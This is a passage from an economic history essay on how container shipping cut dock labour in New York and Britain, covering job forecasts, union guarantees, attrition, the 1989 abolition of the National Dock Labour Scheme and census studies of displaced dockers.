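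In New York they found waste that had nothing to do with containers. The gang had eight men in the hold, four on deck and eight on the dock. All 20 had work only when cargo coming off a ship had to be sorted on the dock. At other times two dockmen were enough. Most piers let the employer send four of the other six into the hold, which left two idle. On piers with stricter rules, all six were idle.

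The Department of Labor published its New York report in July 1964 and its reports on the other nine ports by September. Those nine reports share the same general findings, in which the Department expected the growth of container operations to be "relatively slow." It thought so because containers and specialized ships were expensive, most ordinary ships could not easily handle containers, and ships would waste space carrying empty containers back on routes where trade ran mainly in one direction.

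The Department saw better prospects for cargo strapped to pallets before it reached the pier. Pallets were cheap, existing forklifts could move them, they fitted into ordinary holds, and empty ones took up little room. It also thought containers suited domestic trade better than foreign trade. A profitable route needed plenty of container cargo at both ends, concentrated in a few ports.

The forecast failed within two years, when shipping lines rushed to announce container services to Europe. By early 1967 almost sixty lines offered some container service from the port, and twelve companies had 64 container-carrying vessels on the way. The trade figures in the Port of New York Authority's *Container shipping* (1967) suggest that the Department's own test should have pointed to the North Atlantic. In 1964 New York took in 1.13 million tons of cargo suitable for containers from the ports between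 Bordeaux and Hamburg and sent out 1.10 million, so ships on that route could fill their containers in both directions. Five industrial countries accounted for most of this trade.

The costs the Department listed had kept shipping lines from adopting containers for years, but the Department did not account for competition among the lines. According to the Authority, shipowners had long known the advantages of containers but did little until a few companies announced services, and then the others decided they had to follow.

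The Authority had made the same mistake. Its research for a planning book published about 1963 had found little evidence that container use in foreign trade would grow faster than its slow, steady pace. For its much more detailed 1967 forecast, planners judged how well each commodity in the port's 1964 foreign trade suited a container, considering its value, its freight rate and how easily it could be stolen or damaged. They concluded that 10.5 million of the 13.8 million tons of general cargo could have travelled in containers, and that this would grow to 12.75 million by 1975. They then estimated that 80 percent of the suitable cargo would actually switch to containers on routes serving the ports between Bordeaux and Hamburg, 60 percent on routes serving the Far East and Latin America, and 25 percent on those serving Africa, Australia and other thinly served areas.

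This gave 5.58 million tons on ships carrying only containers and 1.61 million on ships also carrying loose cargo. (The route-by-route table adds up to 1.34 million for the mixed ships, and the Authority did not explain the difference.) The planners added 22.5 percent for military cargo, cargo drawn from other ports and new trade, and admitted this part was speculative. The forecast total for 1975 was 8.8 million tons, almost half of the port's general cargo.

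Two and a half years later the Authority nearly doubled its forecast. According to *Port of New York's growth*, a September 1969 article in Commercial Motor, the terminal planner Maurice de Picciotto said the port had handled about 4.5 million tons in containers in 1968 and expected more than 15 million by 1975. The Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor put the 1969 total at almost 7 million tons, more than 30 percent of the port's general cargo. The 1967 forecast covered only foreign trade, and the later totals may include domestic traffic such as the Puerto Rico service, so the gap between the forecasts may be smaller than it seems.

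Later cargo totals allow a rough check of the forecasts. The Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor's *1977-1978 Annual Report* puts the port's foreign general cargo, in containers or not, at 14.3 million long tons in 1977, down 6.8 percent from the year before, which implies about 15.3 million in 1976. Experts whom the Commission cited in 1970 thought that containers would eventually carry 70 to 85 percent of general cargo. At those shares, between 10.7 and 13 million tons of the 1976 cargo would have travelled in containers. This estimate suggests that the 1967 forecast was too low and the 1969 forecast too high, unless domestic containers made up the difference.

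### The union's price for a smaller gang

In a statement to a federal board of inquiry on 1 October 1964, the International Longshoremen's Association (1964) said it would accept no cut in jobs in its next contract without "the firm assurance of a guaranteed annual wage". It gave no figure for expected job losses, but it thought the changes under discussion would inevitably reduce hours of work. It therefore also asked for protection for the pension fund. Employers paid into the fund for every hour worked, so it would shrink as hours fell, even if the port handled more cargo.

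Three federal mediators had proposed cutting the gang from 20 men to 17, and the union was prepared to discuss this. The mediators disagreed about what the men should get in return. James Reynolds and James Healy proposed that each man receive at least 75 percent of what he had earned in a base period, and that the two sides study an annual wage later. Theodore Kheel proposed guaranteeing every man attached to the industry 1,600 hours' pay a year. The union preferred Kheel's plan. It argued that 75 percent of a low income would not support a family, and that many piers had been closed or quiet during the base period.

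The union largely got its way. The four-year contract cut the gang by three men in stages, gave employers more freedom to move men between tasks, and ended 250 checkers' jobs by attrition. In return, it guaranteed the basic workforce pay for 1,600 hours a year at the ordinary rate. The members voted it down and went on strike, then accepted the same terms in a second vote after union leaders campaigned for them.

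The guarantee was generous for its time. Average hourly earnings in 1963, including overtime, were $3.68. If overtime paid time and a half, the ordinary rate was about $3.26, so the guaranteed 1,600 hours came to roughly $5,200, close to the $5,236 the average man had earned that year.

The union's president, Thomas Gleason, defended the bargain at a government hearing in February 1965. According to the transcript in the U.S. Department of Labor's *President's Panel on Longshoremen's Strike* (1965), Gleason said that 110 men now did work that had taken 315 when he started on the docks, and that the union had lost those jobs without any guarantee. He said the new deal "would not take a job opportunity away from a single individual". Gleason's assurance depended on another part of the deal, an agreement to seek the closing of the register. In 1966 New York and New Jersey passed a law that stopped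 new men from joining the register unless the Commission found that the port needed them. Men already registered would keep their places, but younger men who might have joined them lost the chance.

The guarantee did not protect longshoremen in smaller ports. Philadelphia got a weaker version, to be phased in. Gleason told the hearing that some southern ports handled too little profitable cargo to pay for a guarantee, and he asked for a minimum gang size there instead.

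The 1964 contract as a whole raised pay and benefits by 80 cents an hour over four years. In New York, where men worked about 40 million hours a year, that came to about $32 million a year by the end. The guarantee cost employers money only when a man's work ran short. The average man worked 1,691 hours in 1967–68, so the early cost was probably modest. It would have grown after that, and the guarantee lasted well beyond the first contract. New York's longshoremen and checkers received an average of $21,098 in 1976–77, but that figure combines wages, guarantee payments, and holiday and vacation pay, so it does not show how much employers paid for hours that nobody worked. The union continued to fight over containers. In late 1977 it struck for 59 days against the lines that used automated ships, and automation was again an issue in its 2024 strike.

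### "No regular longshoreman has lost his job"

The Port Authority discussed dockworkers on a single page of its 1967 report. It argued that they should not be counted as a force for or against containers, because they had gained in money, job security and safety. On job security, it claimed that "No regular longshoreman has lost his job" because of containers. It also claimed that regular men could expect steadier work wherever containers arrived, and that containers had created new kinds of job, such as moving the boxes around the yards where they wait for a ship.

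The Port of New York Authority did not define "regular", and the word could cover very different numbers of men. In 1961–62 about 15,000 men worked 1,600 hours or more, and about 22,500 worked at least 700, the usual minimum for a pension. The register listed an average of 22,927 men in 1966–67, about 5,000 fewer than six years earlier. But the Authority could say that none of those 5,000 had lost a regular job to a container, since they had retired, died, found other work or been struck off as casuals. A man who stopped looking for work because he found so little would also leave the register as a casual, so very few men could ever count as regulars who had lost their jobs.

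The Authority's claim about regular men was probably true, but it was in the past tense and described the effects of a change that had hardly begun. The same report said that only a handful of container ships were working in foreign trade. The rest of the report gave estimates for 1975 of cargo by route, berths by terminal and acres by berth, but no estimate of how many longshoremen the port would need.

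The Authority had a stake in the answer because it needed shipping lines to rent its container berths and longshoremen to work them without a strike. It had bought land at Elizabeth, New Jersey, in 1956 and was building the country's largest container terminal there. It had ten container berths at Elizabeth and two at neighbouring Port Newark, and planned 37 in all on that shore by 1975.

The report told shipowners that their costs had risen most on the pier, where containers would save them at least $8 a ton on North Atlantic routes. It also said that mechanical handling would reduce overall labour costs. Part of the saving came from ships spending less time in port, but part had to come from paying for fewer hours of dock work per ton. Total hours could hold steady only if cargo grew fast enough to make up the difference.

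The Authority's own figures show how much growth that would have taken. At Port Newark and Elizabeth, a container berth had proved able to handle 500,000 long tons a year, while most operators of modern conventional piers would have been delighted with 70,000 to 110,000 tons per berth. At those rates, the 5.58 million tons that the Authority expected on all-container ships in 1975 would need about 11 container berths, compared with between 51 and 80 conventional ones.

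The Authority gave no crew sizes for either kind of berth, so output per berth can't be converted into output per worker. A container berth also needed drivers to move boxes between the ship and the 10 to 12 acres of storage behind it. Still, to provide as many hours of work from the same cargo, each container berth would have had to employ four and a half to seven times as much labour as a conventional berth. If it employed the same amount, the hours worked on that cargo would fall by 78 to 86 percent. The Authority expected the cargo that suited containers to grow by only 22 percent between 1964 and 1975.

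In 1969 the Authority did give a number for jobs, when De Picciotto said that the completed expansion would give Port Newark and Elizabeth "a stable work force of 12,000" earning more than $80 million a year. That workforce probably included warehousemen, drivers and others besides longshoremen. In 1973–74 employers hired registered dockworkers for 860,309 days of work in the area that included the two terminals. At the port's average of 179 days per man, that was enough work for about 4,800 men.

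### Men and hours after 1962

The Commission's reports include figures that the employers' association collected for each year ending September 30. The table shows how many longshoremen and checkers worked at all each year and, where the reports give a total, how many hours they worked.

| Year to September | Men | Hours worked (million) | Hours per man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 41,333 | 37.8 | 915 |
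| 1962 | 27,134 | 42.0 | 1,549 |
| 1963 | 28,224 | 40.2 | 1,424 |
| 1968 | 23,565 | 39.8 | 1,691 |
| 1969 | 22,531 | 33.9 | 1,506 |
| 1971 | 17,568 | 30.8 | 1,756 |
| 1973 | 14,967 | | |
| 1977 | 11,587 | | |

Strikes reduced the hours in 1963 and 1969. The 1977 figure comes from a slightly different count, which includes men who received guarantee payments.

Hours worked at the port fell 5 percent between 1962 and 1968, then 23 percent between 1968 and 1971, when container traffic grew from about 4.5 million tons a year to well over 7 million. Only a year or two before the sharp drop began, the Authority had written that no regular man had lost his job. Its claim about steadier work held up better. Men who stayed on the docks averaged more hours in 1971 than in 1962, because the number of men fell faster than the work did.

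Hirings show the same pattern over a longer period. The Commission recorded about 4.7 million hirings in 1963–64 and 2.7 million in 1973–74, a fall of 43 percent. Each hiring was roughly a day's work for one man. The average number of registered men fell by 42 percent, from 26,106 to 15,057, so each man averaged about 180 days of work in both years. On the West Coast, by contrast, hours per man fell by almost a third between 1960 and 1975.

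The two coasts are hard to compare directly because some published figures are mislabeled. The fall from 27,998 to 18,197 in the 1960s, quoted earlier for the whole East and Gulf Coast union, matches the Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor's average registrations for New York alone in 1960–61 and 1970–71. The whole union had more than 80,000 members in 1964. The 35 percent fall therefore describes only New York, where hiring reform was still removing casual workers.

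The Department of Labor made a second prediction in 1964 that proved much more accurate than the one about containers. It suggested that if ports limited the intake of new men and encouraged older ones to retire early, "attrition alone might be adequate" to match the workforce to the work. In New York, nearly 28 percent of dockworkers were 55 or older in 1963. About 1,500 men a year, or 6 percent of the register, were already leaving through death, retirement or a move to other work.

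After the register closed in 1966, it shrank at almost exactly that rate. The number of longshoremen and checkers listed fell from 23,507 in June 1966 to 11,315 in June 1978, an average of 5.9 percent a year. The port could have lost half its dockworkers in twelve years without dismissing any. This does not prove that every man left by choice, because the Commission kept removing men who stopped turning up or broke its rules, and the shortage of work must have pushed some into other jobs or early retirement.

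The Department was right about attrition but wrong about the speed of the change. The men's age and the closed register mattered more than the forecast of technology. The slow loss of work, over a decade or more, also helped. If hours had fallen by half in three years, attrition of 6 percent a year would have left thousands of men living on the guarantee.

The Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor, by contrast, wrote in 1964 that the port needed about 24,500 registered men, because thousands were absent on any given day, and that a substantially smaller register would soon cause serious shortages. Nine years later the port operated with about 15,000.

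The dockworkers who stayed did well. Their average earnings rose from $5,174 in 1960–61 to $11,510 in 1973–74, an increase of about 40 percent after inflation. The total payroll, on which shopkeepers and landlords near the piers depended, rose from $145 million to $173 million but fell by about a quarter after inflation.

### The work moves to New Jersey

The port-wide figures don't show a second loss, because the two sides of the harbour fared very differently. Container terminals needed flat land beside the water and good roads and railways behind it. The Authority found both in the meadows along Newark Bay, and wrote in 1967 that even a terminal for mixed ships would be impractical in a congested part of the city. It expected New York City to keep the remaining loose cargo, mostly at modern piers in Brooklyn. The city government planned its own nine-berth container terminal at Stapleton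 on Staten Island, where it would tear down twelve obsolete piers.

The Commission's hiring figures show where the work had gone by the early 1970s.

| Area | Hirings, 1972–73 | Hirings, 1973–74 | Change | Share of port, 1973–74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 252,902 | 211,545 | −16% | 8% |
| Brooklyn | 1,171,547 | 1,173,671 | 0% | 44% |
| Staten Island | 157,712 | 132,194 | −16% | 5% |
| Newark and Elizabeth area | 782,043 | 860,309 | +10% | 32% |
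| Hudson County, New Jersey | 333,990 | 320,009 | −4% | 12% |

Total hirings hardly changed between the two years, so almost all the change came from work moving within the port. Newark and Elizabeth gained 78,000 days of work, while Manhattan and Staten Island together lost 67,000. By 1973–74 Manhattan had enough work for about 1,200 men at the port's average number of days per man. In December 1973 the Commission merged its four Manhattan hiring centres into one.

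A longshoreman in Manhattan could keep his registration and his guarantee and still lose his job. Seniority in New York depended partly on attachment to a particular pier, so a man who followed the work across the harbour could lose his place in the hiring order. The 1964 contract set up a joint committee to help men move between parts of the port. It did not protect the bars, boarding houses and repair shops that served the old piers.

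In the late 1960s the Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor found that companies away from the piers were doing much of the cargo handling that longshoremen used to do, using workers it had no power to register. New York and New Jersey changed the law in 1969 to cover warehousemen, container repairmen and others who did this kind of work. The Commission had registered 1,928 of them by June 1970, and there were 2,513 by 1978. Over roughly the same years the number of registered longshoremen and checkers fell by more than 9,000.

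The Authority was therefore right that containers created new jobs, but they created far fewer than disappeared from the piers. The count excludes depots outside the Commission's jurisdiction, where employers could hire people who had never worked on a dock. It also includes some warehouse jobs that existed before containers but that the Commission had not yet registered.

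## Britain: guaranteed dock jobs and their abolition in 1989

British dockers had legal protection, while American longshoremen relied on union contracts. From 1947 the National Dock Labour Scheme allowed only registered men to do dock work in Britain's main ports, and from 1972 an agreement between employers and the union ruled out compulsory redundancy. Parliament abolished the Scheme in July 1989. By mid-October employers had made more than four in ten registered dockers redundant.

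### How the Scheme worked

During the Second World War the government guaranteed a minimum wage to dockers who reported for all 11 work periods in the week. The post-war Labour government wanted to keep this security in peacetime. According to Mankelow's *The effects of the 1980s employment legislation in Britain* (1996), the 1947 Scheme covered only 84 of the 319 ports that employed dockers, but these included all the largest. Only about 1,200 of the country's more than 90,000 dockers worked outside it.

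A national board and its local branches, with equal numbers of union and employer members, ran the Scheme. They controlled the register and had the final say on discipline. An employer who gave dock work to an unregistered man without the board's permission committed a crime and could go to prison for three months. A docker who turned up and found no work still received attendance money, and a weekly minimum if his earnings fell short. In return he had to report every day and take whatever job he was given. Some London dockers disliked this because they preferred irregular work with the chance of high pay.

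Casual labour continued under the Scheme, with many registered men still hired by the day from a common pool. On 18 September 1967, employers took the men on permanently, as an inquiry under Lord Devlin had advised. Strikes over the terms broke out at once. According to NZPA's *Sharp Increase In Days Lost At British Docks*, the ports lost 40,862 working days to disputes in the first 37 weeks of 1967 and more than 500,000 in the rest of the year.

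After dockers became permanent employees, a man whose employer closed at first went onto a "temporarily unattached register" and drew basic pay, which the other employers funded through a levy. By 1972 this register had become a major grievance. Lord Aldington, chairman of the Port of London Authority, and Jack Jones, leader of the Transport and General Workers' Union (TGWU), led a committee to find a settlement. According to Commercial Motor's *The container revolution*, they proposed to abolish the register, give dockers more container work, and raise severance pay for unfit men and those over 55 from £2,330 to a maximum of £4,000. The dockers' delegates rejected the plan, and a national strike began on 28 July.

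The agreement that followed banned compulsory redundancy. If an employer went out of business, another had to take on any docker who refused voluntary severance. Many people called this a "job for life", though it guaranteed dockers a place on an employer's payroll whether or not there was work.

From then on ports could cut their workforce only by waiting for men to leave or paying them to go. *Dock Workers* (Hansard, the official record of Parliament) gives an early total of £23.6 million in special severance payments, averaging £3,710 a man, which would cover about 6,400 departures. The government had aimed the higher payments at older and unfit men, but fit men took them too. On Merseyside 2,692 dockers left, and by March 1973 the ports there were short of 1,080 men on an average day, according to Hansard (1973). The Spectator (1974) reported that the more skilled and able-bodied men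 had gone. The guarantee kept employers from choosing who left, and the severance scheme added to the problem by attracting men who could easily find other work.

### Forecasts and fears in the 1960s

In 1965 Sir Arthur Kirby, chairman of the British Transport Docks Board, which ran the state-owned ports, forecast that push-button cargo handling would begin within five years. He expected a high proportion of long-distance trades to be almost completely mechanized within ten years, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Modernisation Of U.K. Docks Urged*. The Board then hired the consultants McKinsey, who delivered reports on containers in 1966 and 1967.

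According to the 1967 report, as quoted by Mankelow, rapid adoption of containers would require large-scale redeployment, and the reduction in dockers handling general cargo "could also be as high as 90%". That figure was an upper limit that depended on rapid adoption, and the quoted passage sets no date. The report was far more candid than the Port of New York Authority's report of the same year, which gave no estimate of how many longshoremen its port would need.

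Darker's *Threat to small haulier in containerization report* summarized the productivity estimates behind McKinsey's conclusions for the road transport trade. A docker at a container berth could handle 600 tons a week, twenty times the existing rate, and fewer than 20 berths could take all of Britain's ocean cargo. At that rate, the same cargo would need 95 percent fewer dockers. A 90 percent cut would fit that estimate if trade doubled, or if about 5 percent of the cargo stayed loose.

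Commercial Motor's *Progress in the Ports?* (1969) noted with surprise that some port employers were now saying containers did not threaten dockers' jobs. These employers expected container repair, equipment leasing and cargo consolidation to employ many of the men who left the berths. The magazine thought thousands of dockers would become redundant if anyone ruthlessly followed the logic of the "notorious McKinsey Report".

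Dockers worried about how many jobs there would be and who would get the new ones. Employers were setting up inland depots where other workers could pack and unpack containers. Dockers accepted that a factory could pack its own goods, but they claimed the work at depots that combined cargo from several owners. The British Shippers' Council, which represented exporters and importers, objected. According to Commercial Motor's *Report pinpoints container depot-overmanning danger*, the Council argued in 1967 that packing needed different skills from dock work and that there was a place for women in it.

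In January 1968 the unions banned container ships from Tilbury, where the Port of London was building new docks down the Thames from the old ones. The ban lasted until April 1970 and protected the dockworkers' bargaining position, but it could not stop shippers from using other ports.

Union leaders preferred the method used at Millwall, in London's older docks, where the Fred Olsen line drove forklifts into ships through side doors and moved cargo in pallet-sized units. This needed more labour than containers and much less capital. In one year tonnage rose from 107,000 to 204,000, and the company aimed for 304,000 the next year with the same workforce of about 240 men. Top weekly pay rose from £29 to £39 in exchange for shift work.

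This was clearly augmentation, since the same men nearly doubled their output and kept their jobs. But it depended on cargo growing as fast as output per man. One popular berth could achieve that by attracting more traffic, but the whole port could not. By 1983 every London dock except Tilbury had closed.

### How the forecasts turned out

Containers spread about as fast as Kirby had predicted. The economists El-Sahli and Upward report that container ships first called at British ports in 1966, and that within ten years containers carried 80 percent of the trade that could go in them. Such goods made up about 30 percent of British trade by weight in 1970.

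In 2017 McKinsey reviewed its old reports, as described on its page *How container shipping could reinvent itself for the digital age*. The full review, *Container shipping: The next 50 years* (Saxon and Stone, 2017), lists what the firm got right and wrong. McKinsey had correctly predicted ships that could carry more than 10,000 containers, when the largest held about 1,000, and a rush by shipping lines that would lead to overcapacity. It had been badly wrong in thinking that five ships could carry all general cargo between Britain and North America, and that 25 could carry all of Europe's. The review quotes these predictions from the 1966 report, so they don't show whether the 90 percent figure for dockers, published a year later, was accurate.

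That figure was close to the eventual result, but the change took decades. In 1966 an average of 48,529 men worked on the docks each day. In 1989, just before abolition, the Scheme ports had 9,319 registered dockers and the ports outside the Scheme had about 4,000. That is a fall of a little over 70 percent, or somewhat more if the 1966 figure left out men who were absent or had no work. El-Sahli and Upward put the fall in the occupation at more than 90 percent between 1961 and 2001.

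Containers caused only part of the decline in dock jobs. According to Hansard (1989), the number of registered dockers fell from 71,846 in 1959 to 45,542 in 1970, about two fifths of the total loss up to 1989. Few containers reached British ports for most of those years. Pallets and forklifts also saved labour, and the 1967 reform came with severance pay for men who agreed to leave.

Hardly anyone in government gave a forecast after that. When a member of Parliament asked in August 1972 for the projected size of the dock labour force at the end of 1974, the minister replied that the Aldington–Jones committee would study the industry in the next phase of its work (Hansard, 1972).

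### London's decline and the rise of Felixstowe

The loss of dockers varied greatly from port to port. In spring 1989 the government gave Parliament these numbers of registered dockers.

| Ports | 1970 | 1989 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 16,573 | 1,739 | −90% |
| Liverpool and Birkenhead | 10,449 | 1,244 | −88% |
| Hull, Goole and Grimsby | 4,470 | 1,563 | −65% |
| Southampton | 1,944 | 681 | −65% |
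| All Scheme ports | 45,542 | 9,310 | −80% |

London's docks were hard for large ships to reach and had poor connections to roads and railways. The port replaced them with Tilbury, closing them one by one from 1967. Yet non-oil cargo fell by only 9 percent between 1970 and 1987, from 30.4 million tonnes to 27.7 million. At the output per man of the late 1980s, the lost cargo would have employed fewer than 200 dockers. The other 14,600 or so jobs disappeared because each man handled about nine times as much cargo, though part of this increase may reflect a shift toward bulk cargo.

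Liverpool also lost trade. Its cargo fell by 46 percent over the same period, so even with the old methods the port would have needed only about half as many men.

Meanwhile, traffic grew at ports outside the Scheme. Felixstowe, on the east coast, had been too small to include in 1947. El-Sahli and Upward estimate that in 1967 it had about 130 dockers and handled 1.1 million tons of foreign trade, compared with 13,280 dockers and 35 million tons in London. It installed container equipment while the Scheme ports were in dispute, and within a few years became Britain's largest container port. Non-Scheme ports handled 10 percent of the country's port traffic in 1967 and nearly 30 percent in 1987, when they handled about half of it by value.

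The Conservative government argued that the Scheme had caused this shift. Norman Fowler, the employment secretary, told Parliament that companies avoided investing near Scheme ports for fear that the rules would cover them too. Felixstowe planned to spend £54 million in 1989, more than the total for the four Scheme ports the opposition had cited as examples of investment. According to the debate in Hansard's *Dock Work Bill*, employers also had to pay registered dockers to stand and watch when a cargo needed specialists. Labour's spokesman, Michael Meacher, replied that productivity in the Scheme ports had risen by 700 percent in twenty years. Mankelow reports an even larger increase, a fourteenfold rise in tons per man between 1965 and 1988.

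Felixstowe and Dover were also better placed for the growing trade with Europe, so the figures can't show how much traffic moved because of the Scheme, but they do give a rough upper limit on the jobs the Scheme ports lost with it. In 1989 those ports handled 70 percent of the trade with 9,400 men. If they had kept their old 90 percent share, they would have needed about 12,000 men at the same output per man, and the register would still have fallen by more than 70 percent since 1970.

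Taxpayers paid much of the cost of reducing the dock workforce. Fowler put public spending on voluntary severance since the early 1970s at more than £420 million in 1989 prices, with another £350 million to keep certain ports open. American employers had paid for their own agreements with dockworkers.

### The forecasts made for abolition

Ministers had privately discussed abolishing the Scheme for some time. In January 1988 a Treasury official wrote the chancellor a brief, *Dock Labour Scheme* (Williams 1988), on the likely cost of compensation. Williams assumed that about 2,000 of some 10,000 registered dockers would lose their jobs in the four years after abolition, and put the government's share of the compensation at £15 million to £20 million. Williams also expected a strike of at least six to eight weeks at the main ports.

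Fowler announced the plan on 6 April 1989 and published the bill the next day. The public case, recorded in Hansard (1989), was that abolition would bring "more investment and more jobs in our ports and in their surrounding areas". A docker with 15 years' service would receive £35,000 if he lost his job by early 1991, or £20,000 if he lost it in the following 18 months. The government and his employer would each pay half. The TGWU voted to strike, but the employers delayed the strike in the courts. The law took effect on 3 July, so dockers who walked out after that no longer had the Scheme's protection against dismissal.

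By 13 October 1989 employers had made 3,938 of 9,221 registered dockers redundant, according to Hansard (1989). In about fifteen weeks, redundancies had reached almost twice the number the Treasury had assumed for four years. The government had set aside £10 million for the year and now expected to spend £90 million. The transport minister, Patrick McLoughlin, said the number was "far higher than had been expected" and showed that ports had been more overmanned than anyone had realized. By 1992 employers had made more than 7,200 dockers redundant.

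The error had several causes. The final terms were more generous than the £25,000 maximum Williams had assumed, so men had more reason to leave. The payments also fell after eighteen months, which gave both sides a reason to act early. About 600 of the men who left Tilbury did so voluntarily. The official count of surplus men, the number on the unattached register, had also become a poor measure of the surplus. It stood at 130 on 30 May 1989, according to Hansard, but since 1972 employers had kept surplus men on their own payrolls, so nobody could see how many there were until employers were free to dismiss them.

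Mankelow, a critic of the government, compares its other assurances with what happened. The employers' association had commissioned a study from Wharton Economic Forecasting Associates, and the government quoted the study's estimate that nearly 50,000 jobs might be created in Scheme areas without the restrictions. The same study forecast that abolition would create 4,180 jobs within five years, mostly in ports and in import and export businesses. Employment in the former Scheme ports fell by 5,500, or 44 percent, between 1988 and 1992. Britain was in a recession for much of that time, but employment in the other ports fell by only 12 percent. A 1993 study for the government by Evans and colleagues found that abolition had not yet appreciably affected British output, and found little sign that the savings had reached the ports' customers.

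Companies employing 93 percent of registered dockers had also promised not to return to casual labour, and Fowler told Parliament that the fear of casual work was "bogus". At Aberdeen, employers dismissed 174 dockers and fish porters within hours of abolition and hired casuals to replace them. In 1993 the head of the port of Tilbury, who as an employer had no reason to exaggerate, wrote to his staff that "many ports turned to casual employment systems with reduced wages" when the Scheme ended.

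The government had also promised dockers the normal legal protection against unfair dismissal. The Port of London Authority dismissed all 19 shop stewards at Tilbury. The stewards won their case at an industrial tribunal in 1991, after the longest hearing in the tribunals' history, but none got his job back. The maximum compensation for most kinds of unfair dismissal was about £9,000.

### What happened to 397 dockers

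El-Sahli and Upward studied how individual dockers fared, rather than the occupation as a whole. They used an Office for National Statistics study that links the census records of everyone in England and Wales born on four dates in the year, about 1 percent of the population. Because the census covers people whether or not they have a job, they could follow men into unemployment, sickness and retirement. They found 397 men who worked as dockers in April 1971 and looked them up again in the 1981, 1991, 2001 and 2011 censuses.

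A simple comparison with other manual workers would mislead, because the dockers were about four years older on average, lived in places with more unemployment, and were more often classified as unskilled (three quarters of them, compared with a sixth of the others). The economists therefore used propensity-score matching. They estimated each man's probability of being a docker from his age, marital status, education, skill level, region and neighbourhood, then compared each docker with up to 100 men outside the transport industry who had almost the same estimated probability. This left 361 dockers and 11,886 similar manual workers.

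The table shows the share of men in work at each census, among those the economists could still find, and the share who had died by then. The dockers' figures are the matched workers' results plus the estimated differences between the two groups.

| Census | In work: dockers | In work: similar workers | Died: dockers | Died: similar workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 73% | 67% | 7% | 10% |
| 1991 | 40% | 41% | 25% | 28% |
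| 2001 | 33% | 27% | 47% | 51% |
| 2011 | 16% | 17% | 67% | 70% |

The share in work falls steeply in both groups mainly because the men were getting old. In 1981, with the guarantee in force, dockers were 6.8 percentage points more likely than similar men to have a job, and their unemployment rate was about 5 percent, compared with 12 percent for the similar men. Both differences are statistically significant, but none of the employment differences after 1981 are.

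Matching changed the results for deaths. Before matching, dockers seemed 9.8 percentage points more likely than other manual workers to have died by 2011. Among the matched men, dockers were 2.9 points less likely to have died, a difference that chance could explain.

The guarantee also kept men in the same occupation. Between 1971 and 1981, dockers who stayed in work were 24 percentage points less likely than similar men to change occupation. In the next decade, which included the guarantee's abolition, they were 11 percentage points more likely to do so. They did not move house more often than other men in any decade.

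El-Sahli and Upward also explain how an occupation can shrink by almost half in ten years without putting its members out of work. They compared 36 manual occupations between 1971 and 1981. Dockers had the lowest rate of new entrants and the sixth-lowest rate of departures. Ports had nearly stopped hiring, so the total fell quickly even though men left at a modest pace, through retirement and severance. New York had shrunk its register in the same way. Several other manual occupations lost a larger share of their jobs in that decade, with more people leaving.

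Other port workers, such as clerks and maintenance men, offer a partial test of whether the guarantee helped the dockers, because the Scheme did not cover them. Of the 424 in the sample, 409 were matched with similar men. They had no advantage over those men in 1981, and by 2011 they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to be in work, mostly because more of them had retired. This supports the view that the guarantee helped the dockers, but the two groups of port workers did different jobs, so the guarantee may not be the only reason their outcomes differed.

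### What the study leaves open

The census does not record earnings, so a docker who became a security guard on half his old wage would count as a success in this study. Research on American workers who lost their jobs suggests that most of their long-run loss comes from lower pay. The study also leaves out severance pay, which benefited the men.

The records begin in 1971, after about a third of the dockers had gone. El-Sahli and Upward suggest that the men who remained probably had the worst prospects elsewhere, which would make their results look worse than those of dockers as a whole. This may be right for those who took severance to go to better jobs, but it does not account for casual workers or men pushed out earlier.

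The sample is also small. Dockers were an estimated 1.1 percentage points less likely to be in work in 1991, but the margin of error runs from about 7.5 points less likely to 5.5 points more likely, so there could still have been a moderate loss of employment after abolition.

The study is also a weak test of abolition. The dockers' average age was 43 in 1971, so by 1989 the typical man in the sample was 61 and near retirement, and some had already left. The economists checked dockers who were 30 or younger in 1971, and so at most 48 in 1989, and found that their advantage in 1981 was even larger. But there were few such men, so the results for them after abolition are even less certain. The 1991 census was also too early to capture everyone made redundant by 1992.

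Dockers did "no worse" than unskilled men in Britain, but those men did very badly in the 1980s and 1990s, as factories closed and demand for their work collapsed. El-Sahli and Upward conclude that a technology which nearly eliminated the dockers' occupation left them about as badly off as unskilled workers in general. They also think the guarantee reduced the long-run harm to dockers rather than just delaying it, though it probably harmed the industry and workers it did not protect.

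### The places around the docks

The results for port towns look worse than those for the dockers. El-Sahli and Upward compared 1,366 local authority districts, some of which had a major port in the 1960s. In 1961, before containers arrived, the employment rate was about one percentage point higher in port districts than in the others. Compared with other districts, the rate in port districts had fallen 2.3 points from its 1961 position by 1981, 4.3 by 1991 and 5.2 by 2001. In 2011 it was still down 4.1 points, which left it about three points below the rate in other districts. Unemployment rose less than employment fell, because many people who lost their jobs eventually retired or stopped looking for work.

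These figures may exaggerate the effect of containers, because port districts might have had more of the industries that declined for other reasons, and the comparison does not adjust for that. The economists also followed people who had worked in port districts in 1971, outside the transport industry, and compared them with similar people elsewhere. The gap in employment was never more than 1.4 points. The loss may have fallen mainly on people who came later and found fewer jobs, as it did on the sons of West Coast longshoremen.

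London had the largest change in its employment rate, which the 2015 version of El-Sahli and Upward's paper reports fell by nearly 13 percentage points between 1961 and 1991, from far above the rate in districts without ports to below it. The port districts of East London lost about 150,000 jobs between 1966 and 1976, around a fifth of the total. The agency that later redeveloped the area, which is the source of these job figures, blamed the closure of the docks. But the whole port of London had fewer than 17,000 registered dockers in 1970, so most of the lost jobs must have been held by other people. Some had worked for warehouses and factories that needed to be near the ships, and containers gave those firms less reason to stay.

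## Whether cheaper shipping created jobs elsewhere

Research supports parts of the usual reply to the losses on the docks, which is that containers created more jobs than they destroyed, in trade, trucking, warehousing and consumer industries. The Pacific Maritime Association (2019), for example, links a decades-long boom in container shipping to job growth in Southern California. Trade grew, many places near container ports grew, and trade probably raised employment in the average American labour market during the 1970s. But no study gives a net count of the jobs containers caused, and there is little sign that former dockworkers got the new ones.

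### How cheaper shipping could create a job

The argument has four steps, and each affects jobs differently.

- Handling costs fall. Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2015), in *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade*, cite McKinsey's figures for Britain and Europe, where a docker moved 1.7 tons an hour in 1965 and 30 tons an hour at a container berth in 1970/71. This removes dock jobs unless cargo grows almost eighteenfold.
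- Trade grows. Exporters hire, while firms that compete with imports lay people off. Customers who pay less for imported goods can spend the difference on something else, which creates jobs that nobody would trace to a ship.
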